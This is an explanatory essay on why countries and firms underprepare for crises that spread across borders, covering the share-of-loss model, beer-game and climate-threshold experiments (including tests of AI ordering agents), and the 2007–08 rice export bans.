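# Why governments and markets fail to prepare for crises that spread across borders, and what this means for governing AI

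## Why a country counts only its own share of the damage: terms and a simple model

Some crises begin in one country and do much of their damage in others. A large bank fails and lenders abroad stop lending, airline passengers carry a virus overseas, or a government bans grain exports and bread prices rise on another continent. Governments and firms often prepare badly for such events, even where preparation would have cost far less than the damage. Researchers in economics, epidemiology, political science and physics offer partly conflicting explanations. Some say that nobody saw the danger. Others say that somebody saw it but the warning never reached the people who could act on it, or that those people were warned but judged that the precaution would mostly help foreigners. The problem matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because a few companies in a few countries build systems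 whose failures could hurt people anywhere.

In *The age of cascading crises* (May 2026), Achim Steiner, who formerly led the United Nations' environment and development programmes, wrote that the international system "continues to be startled" by events that follow a familiar pattern. His examples include the wars in Ukraine and the Sahel, escalation in the Gulf, and an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Uganda that had probably spread undetected for weeks or months. He argues that this happens because states designed their shared institutions after 1945 for slower crises with clear front lines, while shocks now spread from battlefields to energy markets to food supplies.

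A government that looks caught off guard by a crisis may have known about the danger and left it alone because others would get most of the benefit of removing it.

### Terms

A *cascade* is a chain of failures in which each one causes the next, across firms, sectors or countries. When a power line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload and fail in turn. *Systemic risk* is the risk that a whole system fails because its parts depend on one another. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) borrow the example of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall and tied together. Tying them makes each ladder less likely to fall, but if one falls, they all do. Trade links similarly help a country through a bad harvest but can also spread disruption. When the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021,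 the world lost billions of dollars in trade.

A *spillover*, which economists call an externality, is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people outside the country or firm that made it. For example, a factory pollutes a river, and a town across the border pays to filter its water.

Spillovers often lead to a *collective action problem*, in which each actor does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The economist Scott Barrett illustrates this with the Great Lakes in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Canada and the United States might both prefer clean lakes to dirty ones, but each would most like the other to do the cleaning. In a *coordination game*, by contrast, each actor wants to do what the others do. Sweden switched to driving on the right in 1967 to match its neighbours, without a treaty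 having to force it. But in such games a good and a bad outcome can both be stable. If everyone has settled on a poor standard, nobody gains by being the only one to switch.

A *global public good* benefits all countries whether or not they paid for it, as an intact ozone layer does. It therefore invites *free riding*: enjoying the good while leaving others to pay. How much of the good the world gets can depend on different things:

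- **The sum of all efforts.** A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so cutting emissions is an *aggregate-effort* good.
- **The smallest effort.** One country that still has smallpox can reinfect the rest, which makes eradication a *weakest-link* good.
- **The largest single effort.** A private American foundation paid for the research behind the polio vaccines, and the whole world uses them. Knowledge of this kind is a *best-shot* good.

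Problems with the same label can still be different kinds of game. Barrett points out that eradication is a coordination game if the last infected country gains by eliminating the disease once all the others have. If that country would lose by doing so even then, eradication is a collective action problem, and somebody has to pay or press the country to act.

### The model

Suppose a precaution costs *c*. It lowers the probability of some worldwide disaster by Δ*p*, and the disaster would cost the world *L*. A country that would bear a share *s* of the loss gains by paying for the precaution alone only if

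*s* × Δ*p* × *L* > *c*

while the world as a whole gains whenever

Δ*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a disaster would cost the world $1,000 billion, and a $3 billion precaution would make it 2 percentage points less likely. The precaution would reduce the world's expected loss by $20 billion. A country that would bear 10 percent of the loss gains only $2 billion, less than the $3 billion cost, so it declines to pay for the precaution. Its calculation is correct, and it may be well informed.

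Dividing both sides by *c* shows that a country pays alone only for precautions whose worldwide benefit is more than 1/*s* times their cost. A country that would bear a tenth of the damage turns down any precaution that returns less than ten dollars worldwide for each dollar spent, and if it would bear only a hundredth, the threshold rises to a hundred dollars.

Even two countries can fix this by cooperating. If each has a 10 percent share, they could split the cost, pay $1.5 billion each and come out $500 million ahead. Barrett states the general condition as B₁ + … + B_N > C > B₁, where C is the cost and B₁ is the benefit to the country with the most to gain. No country would pay by itself, though together they would profit. He thinks countries will probably manage to supply an all-or-nothing good like this if they coordinate. Goods that come in small increments, such as emission cuts,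 are harder to supply. Cooperation is also harder in large groups, where a threat to stop cooperating hurts those who make it and so loses its force.

Smallpox eradication provides a rough check on the formula. Barrett reports that ending the disease saved the world about $1.35 billion a year, including $150 million in the United States. International assistance to the campaign totaled $98 million. At his discount rate of 3 percent, the American savings alone were worth about $5 billion, some fifty times the assistance. By the formula, the United States should have paid for all the assistance itself, even if success was unlikely. Yet voluntary contributions were meager, and the campaign nearly failed. A country that meets the formula's condition gains by paying alone, but it may still wait if it expects someone else to pay.

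One US rule comes close to making agencies count only domestic damage. Circular A-4 is the White House budget office's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of regulations. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023), the 2003 version instructs agencies to focus on effects on American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately. The budget office expanded the guidance on foreign effects in a 2023 draft and adopted a final revision that November. It then withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025). That same month, the White House's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154 Entitled Unleashing American Energy* (2025) applied the 2003 text to greenhouse gases in the few cases where agencies would still put a price on them. The Obama administration had earlier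 counted worldwide damage from carbon, as the National Law Review recounts, and the first Trump administration halted the effort.

A country may have a self-interested reason to count damage abroad. If the United States counts damage in India, India may start to count damage in the United States. In *Advice on Guidance*, one of the peer reviewers of the 2023 draft grants that this could make an international agreement more likely, but calls the benefit uncertain because it depends on negotiation and compliance. The reviewer would keep domestic effects first. The circular governs how officials do their analysis, but ministers can overrule that analysis in either direction, so the rule is better evidence of what governments measure than of what they finally do.

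The same inequality applies to firms, but limited liability caps their losses. Shareholders cannot lose more than they have invested, so a company worth $50 billion that could set off a $1,000 billion disaster bears at most 5 percent of the loss, even if it is entirely to blame.

The model also suggests that countries will prefer precautions that protect themselves, such as vaccine stockpiles, over those that protect everybody, such as stopping a bioterrorist attack at the source. Barrett therefore expects governments to spend too little on preventing such attacks and relatively more on limiting the damage at home, so a country can have a large preparedness budget and still have done almost nothing to prevent a disaster.

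### What a forecast is worth

The same reasoning applies to finding out about a danger. A forecast has value to a decision-maker only if it could change their decision.

The earlier example can also include a forecasting service, with the other numbers unchanged. The service has a 40 percent chance of finding a serious danger, in which case the $3 billion precaution cuts the probability of disaster by 5 points. It has a 60 percent chance of finding none, in which case the precaution achieves nothing. On average, the precaution still cuts the probability by 2 points.

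| Who decides | With no forecast | If the danger is serious | If there is none | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world, as one payer | Pays | Pays | Saves the money | $1.8 billion |
| Country with 10% of the loss | Declines | Pays | Declines | $0.8 billion |
| Country with 5% of the loss | Declines | Declines | Declines | Nothing |

For the country with 5 percent, even the worst news raises its own benefit from acting to only $2.5 billion, which is less than the cost. Since no forecast would lead it to act, it has no reason to fund the forecast, read it or keep the forecasters on the payroll. The country with 10 percent does have a reason to buy the forecast, but it gains much less than other countries do. If it buys the forecast and acts on bad news, the rest of the world gains $18 billion on average without paying anything.

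Arnscheidt and colleagues similarly write that national and international institutions have little incentive to understand large unprecedented events, let alone prepare for them. Barrett found that even after a revision in the mid-2000s, the international rules on disease outbreaks did not provide the capacity to watch for outbreaks.

But this argument is incomplete. A country that would never pay to prevent a disaster may still want early warning of it, so that it can fill its warehouses or close its airports. Where such self-defence works, governments have good reason to look for signs of a disaster, but no reason to tell other countries what they find.

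### Failures to see, to pass on and to act

Preparation can fail because nobody recognised the danger, because the warning did not reach the people who could respond, or because those people received it and did nothing useful. Each failure needs a different remedy, and better detection does not help if the people who could respond already have the warning.

Governments and outside observers seem not to have foreseen the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. According to *Dealing with femtorisks in international relations* (Frank, Collins and colleagues, 2014), they were watching organised Islamist movements and had no model of a leaderless revolt by young, secular city-dwellers. By contrast, Chinese authorities knew about SARS, the respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, but kept it secret. Barrett notes that international law at the time obliged states to report only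 plague, cholera and yellow fever. A country that reports an outbreak can immediately lose trade and visitors, while most of the benefit goes abroad, so the share model applies to concealing a threat as well as failing to act on one.

Frank and colleagues give an example of a failure to act from 1998, when Brooksley Born, who chaired the US commission that oversees futures markets, warned about credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) and other derivatives. Senior officials dismissed her warning. The market in those swaps was then $180 billion, a small fraction of the industry's assets. It grew to $6 trillion by 2004 and $58 trillion by 2007, and regulators did not revisit the question as it grew. The case began as a failure to act and became a failure to see as the market grew, and many real cases are similarly hard to classify as one or the other.

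*Femtorisks*, the word in that paper's title, are threats from actors too small to show up in the usual analysis of world politics, such as a rogue trader, a group of dissidents, or someone who leaks secrets. Such an actor may be harmless alone, but in a tightly connected system one person's act can help bring down governments, as a Tunisian man's self-immolation did. The paper stretches the category rather far by including climate change, but small actors are a hard case for the share model because a trader who can ruin a bank bears almost none of the loss, and treaties between states do not bind him directly.

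### Unstable networks, or badly placed incentives?

In *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, Dirk Helbing (2013) argues that strongly linked systems can become unstable even when the people in charge are skilled, well informed and doing their best. This differs from the problem described so far, which arises because people count the wrong losses.

Helbing's clearest example is a crowd. As people pack together, accidental pushes pass from body to body and add up. Above a critical density, the forces throw people off their feet, others fall over them, and some suffocate. This can happen even when nobody behaves badly, and policing behaviour cannot reliably prevent it. Helbing sees something similar in banking before 2008. He quotes the British Academy's reply to the Queen, who had asked why nobody foresaw the crisis. The Academy wrote that everyone seemed to be doing their own job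 properly, but that they failed to see how it all added up.

He also ran simulations. In one, an infection spreads over a grid of 2,500 points, a few of which have long-distance links representing air travel. Sick points can recover, but treatment costs money, and only healthy points earn any. Treatment keeps the infection under control until the budget runs out, and then the infection spreads explosively. He concludes that it is worth stopping a cascade at the very beginning, when the damage is small and may not even look threatening. In another simulation, agents on a network play a game like the Great Lakes one, copying whichever neighbour did best. Adding links at first helps cooperation spread, but adding them past a threshold destroys it.

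He recommends remedies from engineering: backup systems that work on different principles from the main one, limits on size, fewer connections, and deliberate weak points that break early, like fuses.

Galaz, Tallberg and colleagues (2017), in *Global Governance Dimensions of Globally Networked Risks*, object to this whole body of work. They write that it has taught us much about the anatomy of such risks, but that its prescriptions rest on "naïve assumptions" about how states and other actors behave. They point to decades of social science findings on international institutions, norms and law, crisis management, innovation and legitimacy. Their criticism applies to the fuse. Somebody has to install it, and the country or bank next to it is harmed by the break while everyone further along is protected. Helbing's engineering does not solve this share problem, because his simulated agents can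 copy their neighbours and move away but cannot sign a treaty or pay one another to cooperate. The social sciences do not offer a finished alternative either. *Connected Risks, Connected Solutions* (2015), an earlier Stockholm Resilience Centre report by several of the same researchers, called its own insights fragmented, if complementary.

Helbing also identifies a problem for the share model, which needs an expected loss. He shows that in some strongly linked systems, the sizes of failures are so unequal that the average does not exist mathematically. Real losses are limited by how much the world has to lose, so they do have an average, but it depends almost entirely on a few enormous events that may not have happened yet. Two honest analysts could therefore differ tenfold in their estimates of *L*.

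In practice, we can tell the two explanations apart. If people received a warning, believed it and still did nothing, incentives are the more likely explanation. Helbing's explanation fits better if they took sensible precautions and the system collapsed anyway.

### Why known disasters look more predictable than they were

Warning signs are easier to identify after a disaster than before it. Frank and colleagues concede that analysts could identify many signals of the Arab uprisings afterwards, but policy makers had no framework for using them beforehand. Arnscheidt and colleagues admit in a footnote that statistical warning signs of abrupt change have often worked better on past events than on future ones. One of Steiner's own examples, the UN Environment Programme's 2007 report on Sudan, has the same weakness. It traced the Darfur conflict partly to declining rainfall and degraded land,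 but it was a post-conflict assessment, written after security analysts had failed to prevent the war.

Studying only the disasters that happened makes the distortion worse. Suppose ten disasters occurred and people had warned about nine of them, but those nine warnings were among 450 equally serious ones issued over the same years. Only 2 percent of the warnings came true, so a precaution that always worked would lower the probability of disaster by an average of 2 percentage points, as in the worked example. A country that bears a tenth of the loss could be right, judged by its own interests alone, to ignore all 450 warnings, even though this would leave the world much worse off. Investigators who read only the nine correct warnings will mistake that choice for a failure to see the danger.

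The record also leaves out disasters that did not happen. Steiner describes the *FSO Safer*, a decaying tanker that held more than a million barrels of oil off Yemen during a war. The UN led an operation that involved negotiating across the front lines and pumping the oil into another vessel. If the hull had broken first, the *Safer* would be remembered as a disaster that everyone saw coming.

Cascades can still be foreseen, but it matters what one tries to predict. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in *Global Systemic Stresses*, separate triggers, such as the lightning strike that starts a forest fire, from stresses, such as the drought that came before it. Triggers are mostly random, while stresses build over years and analysts can track them. *Systemic Cascading Risks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against dismissing long causal chains. A chain of four steps, each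 with even odds, has only a one in sixteen chance of running to the end. But a shock to a network can do harm by many routes, so *some* cascade can be likely even when each particular one is unlikely.

A forecast of this looser kind is hard to prove wrong. Lawrence and colleagues list fourteen stresses, including the spread of AI, that act on nine global systems. They argue that as long as stresses worsen, some trigger will almost inevitably occur. With fourteen stresses on the list, nearly any crisis can be matched to one afterwards. A warning counts as foresight only if it is dated before the event and names the route the damage would take.

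## Two experiments: a supply chain and a shared catastrophe threshold

Real crises usually mix honest mistakes with bad incentives, so it is hard to tell which caused the failure. In a laboratory, researchers can remove one and see whether people still fail. Four players in the beer distribution game share a single goal but still run up costs ten times higher than necessary. In an experiment by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, groups know that a loss is coming and can afford to prevent it, but many don't.

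### The beer distribution game

Teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the game decades ago to introduce management students to economic dynamics. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987; journal version 1989) used it as an experiment.

Four players form a team as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week, customers buy beer from the retailer, who ships it from stock and orders more from the wholesaler. The wholesaler orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each player decides only how much to order. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and a case owed but not delivered costs $1. Beer arrives three to four weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Players may not communicate, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Everyone puts $1 into a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest total cost,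 so nobody gains by hurting a teammate.

At the start, customers buy four cases a week, and each player orders four and holds 12 in stock. The only outside change is that customers buy eight cases a week from week 5 until the end.

The retailer now ships eight cases a week and receives four, so the stock falls to eight in week 5, four in week 6 and zero in week 7. Extra beer ordered in week 5 arrives in week 8 or 9, when the retailer may already owe customers beer. It therefore makes sense to order more than eight cases for a while, to clear the backlog and refill the shelves. But the wholesaler sees only a jump in orders and cannot tell how much of it is restocking. The wholesaler's own stock then runs down, and the same thing happens at the distributor and the factory. These are the averages from Sterman's eleven games:

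| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of largest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |
| Lowest stock (minus means beer owed) | | −25 | −46 | −45 | −23 |
| Week of lowest stock | | 20 | 22 | 20 | 22 |
| Highest stock | | 20 | 41 | 49 | 50 |
| Week of highest stock | | 28 | 27 | 30 | 26 |
| Cost | | $383 | $635 | $630 | $380 |
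| Benchmark cost | | $46 | $50 | $54 | $54 |

Customers had raised their orders by four cases a week, and the factory eventually raised its orders by 28. Around week 20 the players owed large amounts of beer. Then everything they had ordered during the shortage arrived, stocks piled up, and orders collapsed. Supply-chain researchers call this the *bullwhip effect*: swings in orders grow larger from customer to factory.

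The average team spent $2,028. Calculating the best possible play was too complex, so Sterman simulated a simple ordering rule that used only the information players had. With the best settings he found, the rule cost $204.

He then fitted the same rule to each player's actual orders:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer already on order)

Here α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the beer on order that the player takes into account, so a player with β = 0 forgets each order until it arrives. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of the beer on order. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't come yet.

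The factory player in a team called Grizzly had a β of zero, meaning the player ignored beer already on order, and tried to close about two-thirds of the gap between desired and actual stock every week. The player placed three such orders before any of the beer arrived. The factory's orders peaked at 50 cases in weeks 18 and 19, and its stock later reached 69 cases, while the distributor cut its orders to about five a week. In another team, Suds, the distributor's orders varied more, but the factory player counted everything on order, and the factory's orders varied slightly less than the distributor's.

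After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew orders rising to between 12 and 40 cases and then crashing. Some did not believe him when he showed them the real pattern. Few blamed their own decisions, and many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand. Sterman grants that forecasts would probably help, but even a perfect one would not stop a player who ignores the beer on order from ordering too much.

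So people in a supply chain can produce a crisis out of almost nothing, even when they all share the same goal. The retailer cannot tell the others what customers are buying, but this seems to explain only part of the problem. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told every player the probabilities of different levels of customer demand and removed the usual commercial causes of swings in orders, including price changes and bulk ordering. The bullwhip effect remained. Players failed to see the consequences of their past orders, even though they had written those orders on their own record sheets.

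This partly supports Helbing's argument that tightly linked systems can fail while everyone does their best. But the benchmark rule kept costs low under the same delays and lack of information, so the players' ordering habits produced the large swings that the chain's structure made possible.

### Would real firms make this mistake?

Sterman himself says it is "not credible" that managers forget what they have on order. He suggests that in real markets, each firm knows its own orders and building projects but not those of its competitors, so together they overbuild. He names commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components as markets with both long delays and poor knowledge of rivals' plans, but says the idea needs testing. In US data for 1947–1987, he found that production of raw materials varied by 10 percent around its trend, compared with 6 percent for consumer goods.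 The game predicts this pattern, but price changes and bulk ordering could also produce it.

The stakes were small, but Sterman cites experiments in which larger rewards did not improve performance and sometimes worsened it. His players included executives as well as students, and *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which students and managers did about equally well. A bigger worry is that Sterman threw out 37 of 48 games because of bookkeeping errors. But the games with the largest swings were slightly more likely to contain errors, so the remaining eleven probably understate the swings.

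Fu and Gonzalez, at Carnegie Mellon University, object that people can learn, since players in their experiments improved significantly with repeated practice. Such learning can help a brewery, which restocks every week, but it helps less with pandemics or financial crises, which officials may face once in a career.

### AI agents in the beer game

Long and colleagues gave all four roles to AI agents built on language models and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model. They compared the results with those of more than 100 students at Georgia Tech. With no special help, agents using the small model Qwen-3 4B spent 77 percent less than the students, and those using GPT-5 mini spent 33 percent less. The best set-up, which added spending limits and shared data on customer demand, cut costs by 80 percent. In an earlier article, *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, the same team wrote that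 such systems "overcame the bullwhip effect".

In their 2026 paper, the researchers are less optimistic about the agents' reliability. GPT-5 mini's supply chain cost 3,927 on average but 8,644 in its worst run, although the game was the same each time. In another test, customers ordered four cases every week, yet the agents' orders still differed from run to run, and the variation was greater closer to the factory. Having each agent answer 100 times and use the most common answer did not help. The researchers conclude that the main problem is the models' poor ordering policies, including a tendency to overlook goods ordered but not yet received, rather than random noise.

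Training a single model on the experience of all four positions cut Qwen's average cost from 1,585 to 952 and the cost of its worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. Training four separate models, each only on its own costs, reduced the swings a little, but the extreme orders remained. Long and colleagues stress the value of feedback on the whole chain's costs. But their best version of the shared model also scored each agent on its own costs, so the pooled experience may have mattered more.

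*How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested newer models and added an early warning. An importer replaces the distributor, and a port now lies between the factory and the importer. On day 11 all four agents learn that a typhoon has a 50 percent chance of closing the port on day 17. On day 15 the forecast changes to 70 or 30 percent, and these probabilities are accurate. The agents are instructed to minimise the cost of the whole chain.

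A simple rule in which only the importer stocked up, by half the expected shortage, gained slightly from the warning. None of the AI chains gained on average:

| Model running the chain | Extra orders before the port decision, compared with covering the expected shortage* | Change in expected cost due to the warning | Share of goods on order that agents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.9 times | +17 | 69–90% |
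| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.8 times | +26 | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3 times | +62 | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.4 times | +169 | 27% at most |

*When the forecast turned towards the port.

For scale, a well-run chain cost about 593 in normal weather. The increases for Opus and Sonnet occurred in all ten demand patterns that Joo and colleagues tried, while those for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Ten patterns is a small sample, and the models ran at a low reasoning setting. *MANGO Arena* (2026), which reports a similar test, also warns that results can vary enough between runs to reverse conclusions about which model is better, so the ranking in the table deserves little weight.

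A warning can do harm for the same reason even when no AI is involved. Joo and colleagues also simulated a mechanical rule that made every firm stock up by the expected shortage, and it raised costs by 63. The retailer and wholesaler emptied the importer's warehouse before the port closed, which moved the spare stock away from the one firm that needed it. The warning was accurate and every firm acted on it, but the chain would have done better without it.

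### A shared catastrophe threshold

Beer-game teams fail because they misunderstand the system they are in. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) gave players a problem they could understand, but in which their private interests conflicted with the group's. Climate talks inspired the experiment, but the instructions did not mention climate.

Four hundred students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany played in groups of ten. Each player had €11 to contribute up to ten cheap chips at 10 cents each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid all ten players 5 cents, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost a sum of money. Each player also received €20 that they could not spend on chips, so that nobody would go home in debt. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and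 pledged an amount, but neither was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, they played once for money.

Ten groups played each of four versions. When the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel set its value after everyone had contributed, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Threshold (chips) | Loss per player | Groups that averted the loss | Average group contribution |
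|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 155.5 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 79.9 |

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the nine other players give 15 chips each. The tenth player's 15 chips cost €6, pay back 75 cents and prevent a €15 loss, so contributing leaves that player €9.75 better off. If the others give nothing, no single player can reach 150, so the tenth player does best by giving nothing too. Both outcomes are stable, which makes this a coordination game. The pledges help everyone settle on the good outcome. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (2013), Barrett wrote that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement". The two groups that failed with a known threshold failed because one person in each gave far less than promised.

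If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 makes the loss 1 percentage point less likely. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip pays each player, but an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the whole group. This is the inequality from the previous section, with each player bearing a tenth of the loss. Cheap chips alone cannot take the group past 100, where the loss is still certain, so a selfish player contributes nothing. Not counting the reserve, each player would finish €10 ahead if all ten gave everything, and €4 behind if nobody gave.

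Real players were more generous than that, and many gave all ten of their cheap chips. Each of these chips cost the player 10 cents and paid the group 50 cents in all. But these contributions rarely made the loss less likely, because it was certain unless the group gave more than 100 chips. Only four of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold did so. The best of them cut the chance of a loss to 80 percent, and all four suffered the loss when the wheel was spun.

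These groups failed even though they knew the danger. When Barrett and Dannenberg asked players to estimate the threshold and the loss, the average answers matched the true averages. Where only the threshold was uncertain, the average group pledged about 158 chips, which would have given it a 58 percent chance of escaping the loss, but contributed about half that many. In that version, 82 percent of players gave less than they had pledged, compared with 2 percent when the threshold was known. Players explained that they had used their proposals to encourage others to give. In the three-way division from the previous section, this counts as a failure to act.

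### How precise a warning has to be

It is natural to hope that better science would solve this by narrowing the range. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how narrow it must be. If the range is *R* chips wide, one more chip inside it lowers the probability of the loss by 1/*R*, which is worth €15/*R* to the buyer. An expensive chip costs 95 cents after its 5-cent payback. Buying it therefore pays only if

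*R* ≤ 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

Below that width, full cooperation is stable, and above it free riding returns. They tested three new ranges on another 300 students and compared them with two versions from 2012:

| Threshold range | Average group contribution | Result for ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 150.9 | 8 averted the loss | 98% |
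| 145–155 | 153.5 | 4 made themselves safe; 6 still faced a 20–70% risk | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | None averted the loss | 55% |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | None averted the loss | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | None averted the loss; 1 cut the risk to 93% | 18% |

When the threshold was between 140 and 160 chips, the best group gave 139, so even that group was certain to lose. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 raised contributions by half, but no group avoided the loss. Research that makes a forecast much better, but not good enough, may therefore affect how much governments spend without changing the outcome. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when a threshold is this uncertain, fear of crossing it is not enough to deter free riders, and another deterrent is needed, such as the trade restrictions in the ozone treaty.

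Other experiments cast some doubt on how sharp this dividing line is. Barrett and Dannenberg's review of earlier threshold games reports that moderate increases in uncertainty had no significant effect. Those games typically had five players, several rounds and no communication, so the design may matter a good deal. The finding that an uncertain *loss* does no harm is also limited, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, was larger than the €5.25 a player could save by withholding 15 chips. A game in which the loss might be zero would be a harder test.

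Barrett and Dannenberg randomly assigned students to every version of the game, with only a few euros at stake, so the difference between eight successes in ten and none in ten is more trustworthy than either figure as a forecast of what governments would do. Ten identical players have no reason to argue about who should pay more, while countries differ in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, which should make agreement harder. On the other hand, governments meet again and can reward or punish one another, and these students played for money only once.

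## The food export bans of 2006–2008: how protecting each market raised the world price

The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's game lost money because too few of them contributed. Governments can also cause themselves a shared loss by acting, if each acts only to protect itself, as they did in the food crisis of 2007–08. To keep food affordable for their own people, exporting countries restricted rice exports, and importing countries cut tariffs and bought rice months ahead. The world price of rice tripled between November 2007 and late April 2008, despite a record harvest that year.

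### From dear wheat to a rice panic

Wheat and maize prices rose first, more than doubling on world markets from January 2006 to October 2007, while rice rose only 12 percent. In a US Department of Agriculture report, *Factors Behind the Rise in Global Rice Prices in 2008*, Childs and Kiawu (2009) attributed the general rise mainly to growing incomes, biofuels, tight grain supplies and new investors in commodity markets.

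The shock passed from wheat to rice through India. After a poor crop in 2006, India had to import 6.7 million tonnes of wheat, which embarrassed the government in a country proud of feeding itself. With state and national elections coming, the government chose to import less wheat and keep more rice at home, which Slayton (2009) describes in *Rice Crisis Forensics* as electioneering. In October 2007 it stopped exports of all rice except basmati, a premium variety. Three weeks later it replaced the ban with a minimum export price of $425 a tonne, about $100 more than comparable Pakistani rice. Vietnam had already stopped new commercial sales. Together, India and Vietnam had supplied 34 percent of world rice exports in 2007.

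China then announced an export tax in December, and Egypt and Cambodia banned exports in late March 2008. India returned to an outright ban on 1 April. By early May, only Thailand and the United States among the six largest exporters had no official limits, and Thai traders were holding rice back, hoping for a higher price. Among importing countries, Nigeria, Iran, Indonesia, Bangladesh and Ghana cut their tariffs.

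The Philippines, the world's largest importer, did most to turn the shortage into a panic. Vietnam delivered only about half of the 622,000 tonnes it had sold to the Philippines for the first quarter of 2008, and by early February the Philippine food agency had eight days' supply left instead of the usual 15. Like a beer-game player whose deliveries are late, the agency ordered more. Slayton's figures for Vietnam's sales to the agency show the result:

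| Date | Vietnamese rice sold (tonnes) | Price per tonne, including freight |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2007 | 411,000 | $410 |
| 29 January 2008 | 300,000 | $481 |
| 11 March | 200,000 | $716 |
| 17 April | 80,000 | $1,200 |
| 5 May | None; tender abandoned | |
| 20 June | 360,000 (direct deal between governments) | $935 (estimate) |

News of the April price set off a run on rice in Ho Chi Minh City, where prices doubled in two days even though the export ban was meant to protect Vietnamese shoppers. People who expected others to hoard had good reason to hoard too. The economist Peter Timmer said he had bought six boxes himself, according to KUNC's *How Fear Drove World Rice Markets Insane* (2011).

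The panic eased in May, after the Philippines withdrew from the market and the United States let Japan re-export more than 1.5 million tonnes of imported rice it had in storage. Vietnam resumed sales in June. By mid-December the benchmark Thai price had fallen from over $1,000 a tonne to $515. Japan had still not sold any of its rice to the Philippines by April 2009, so the news that the rice was available seems to have lowered prices more than actual deliveries did. A weak dollar and expensive oil had also pushed rice prices up, but neither explains why they tripled in six months while world stocks were growing.

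### Why equal insulation cancels out

Economists call it *price insulation* when governments use export limits or import-tariff cuts to keep domestic prices from following world prices. *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms* (Martin and Anderson, 2011) shows what happens when many countries do this at once.

Their model starts from the condition that the world cannot consume more grain than it has:

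Σ [*Sᵢ*(*pᵢ*) + *vᵢ*] = Σ *Dᵢ*(*pᵢ*)

Here *pᵢ* is the domestic price in country *i*, *Sᵢ* is what its farmers supply at that price, *vᵢ* is the effect of good or bad weather, and *Dᵢ* is what its people buy. A trade barrier separates the domestic price from the world price *p\**:

*pᵢ* = *Tᵢ* × *p\**

With a 25 percent import tariff, *T* is 1.25. If an export tax holds the domestic price 20 percent below the world price, *T* is 0.8. Cutting a tariff and raising an export tax therefore both lower *T*.

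The world price affects how much people grow and eat only through domestic prices. Suppose trade is free, the price is 100, and a bad harvest means that domestic prices must rise to 130 before people cut back enough. Without insulation, the world price rises to 130. Now suppose every country lowers its *T* from 1 to 0.8. At a world price of 130, people would pay only 104 and try to buy more grain than exists. Buyers therefore push the world price up to 162.50, where 0.8 × *p\** = 130. Consumers pay 130, as they would have without the measures. The only difference is that importing countries pay exporting countries an extra 32.50 for each unit of grain traded.

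Martin and Anderson compare this to a stadium crowd standing up to see better: "no one gets a better view by standing", but anyone who stays seated sees less. In the same example, buyers in one small country would pay:

| | Other countries do not insulate | Other countries insulate |
|---|---|---|
| This country does not insulate | 130 | 162.50 |
| This country insulates | 104 | 130 |

A country that insulates its market from world prices lowers what its own buyers pay, whatever other countries do. No country would therefore have an interest in keeping a promise not to insulate, which makes this a collective action problem rather than a coordination game.

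Governments usually let part of a world price change reach domestic buyers. If that share is θ, and a bad harvest requires domestic prices to rise by 10 percent, the world price has to rise by 10/θ percent, so insulation multiplies any shock by 1/θ. At θ = 0.5, which Martin and Anderson considered realistic for rice and wheat, the shock doubles. The variance, a measure of how widely prices swing, rises with the square of the multiplier, so it quadruples. At θ = 0.15, the multiplier is 6.7 and the variance is 44 times as large. Martin and Anderson took the value 0.15 from a proposal in world trade talks for an import duty that would offset 85 percent of a price change.

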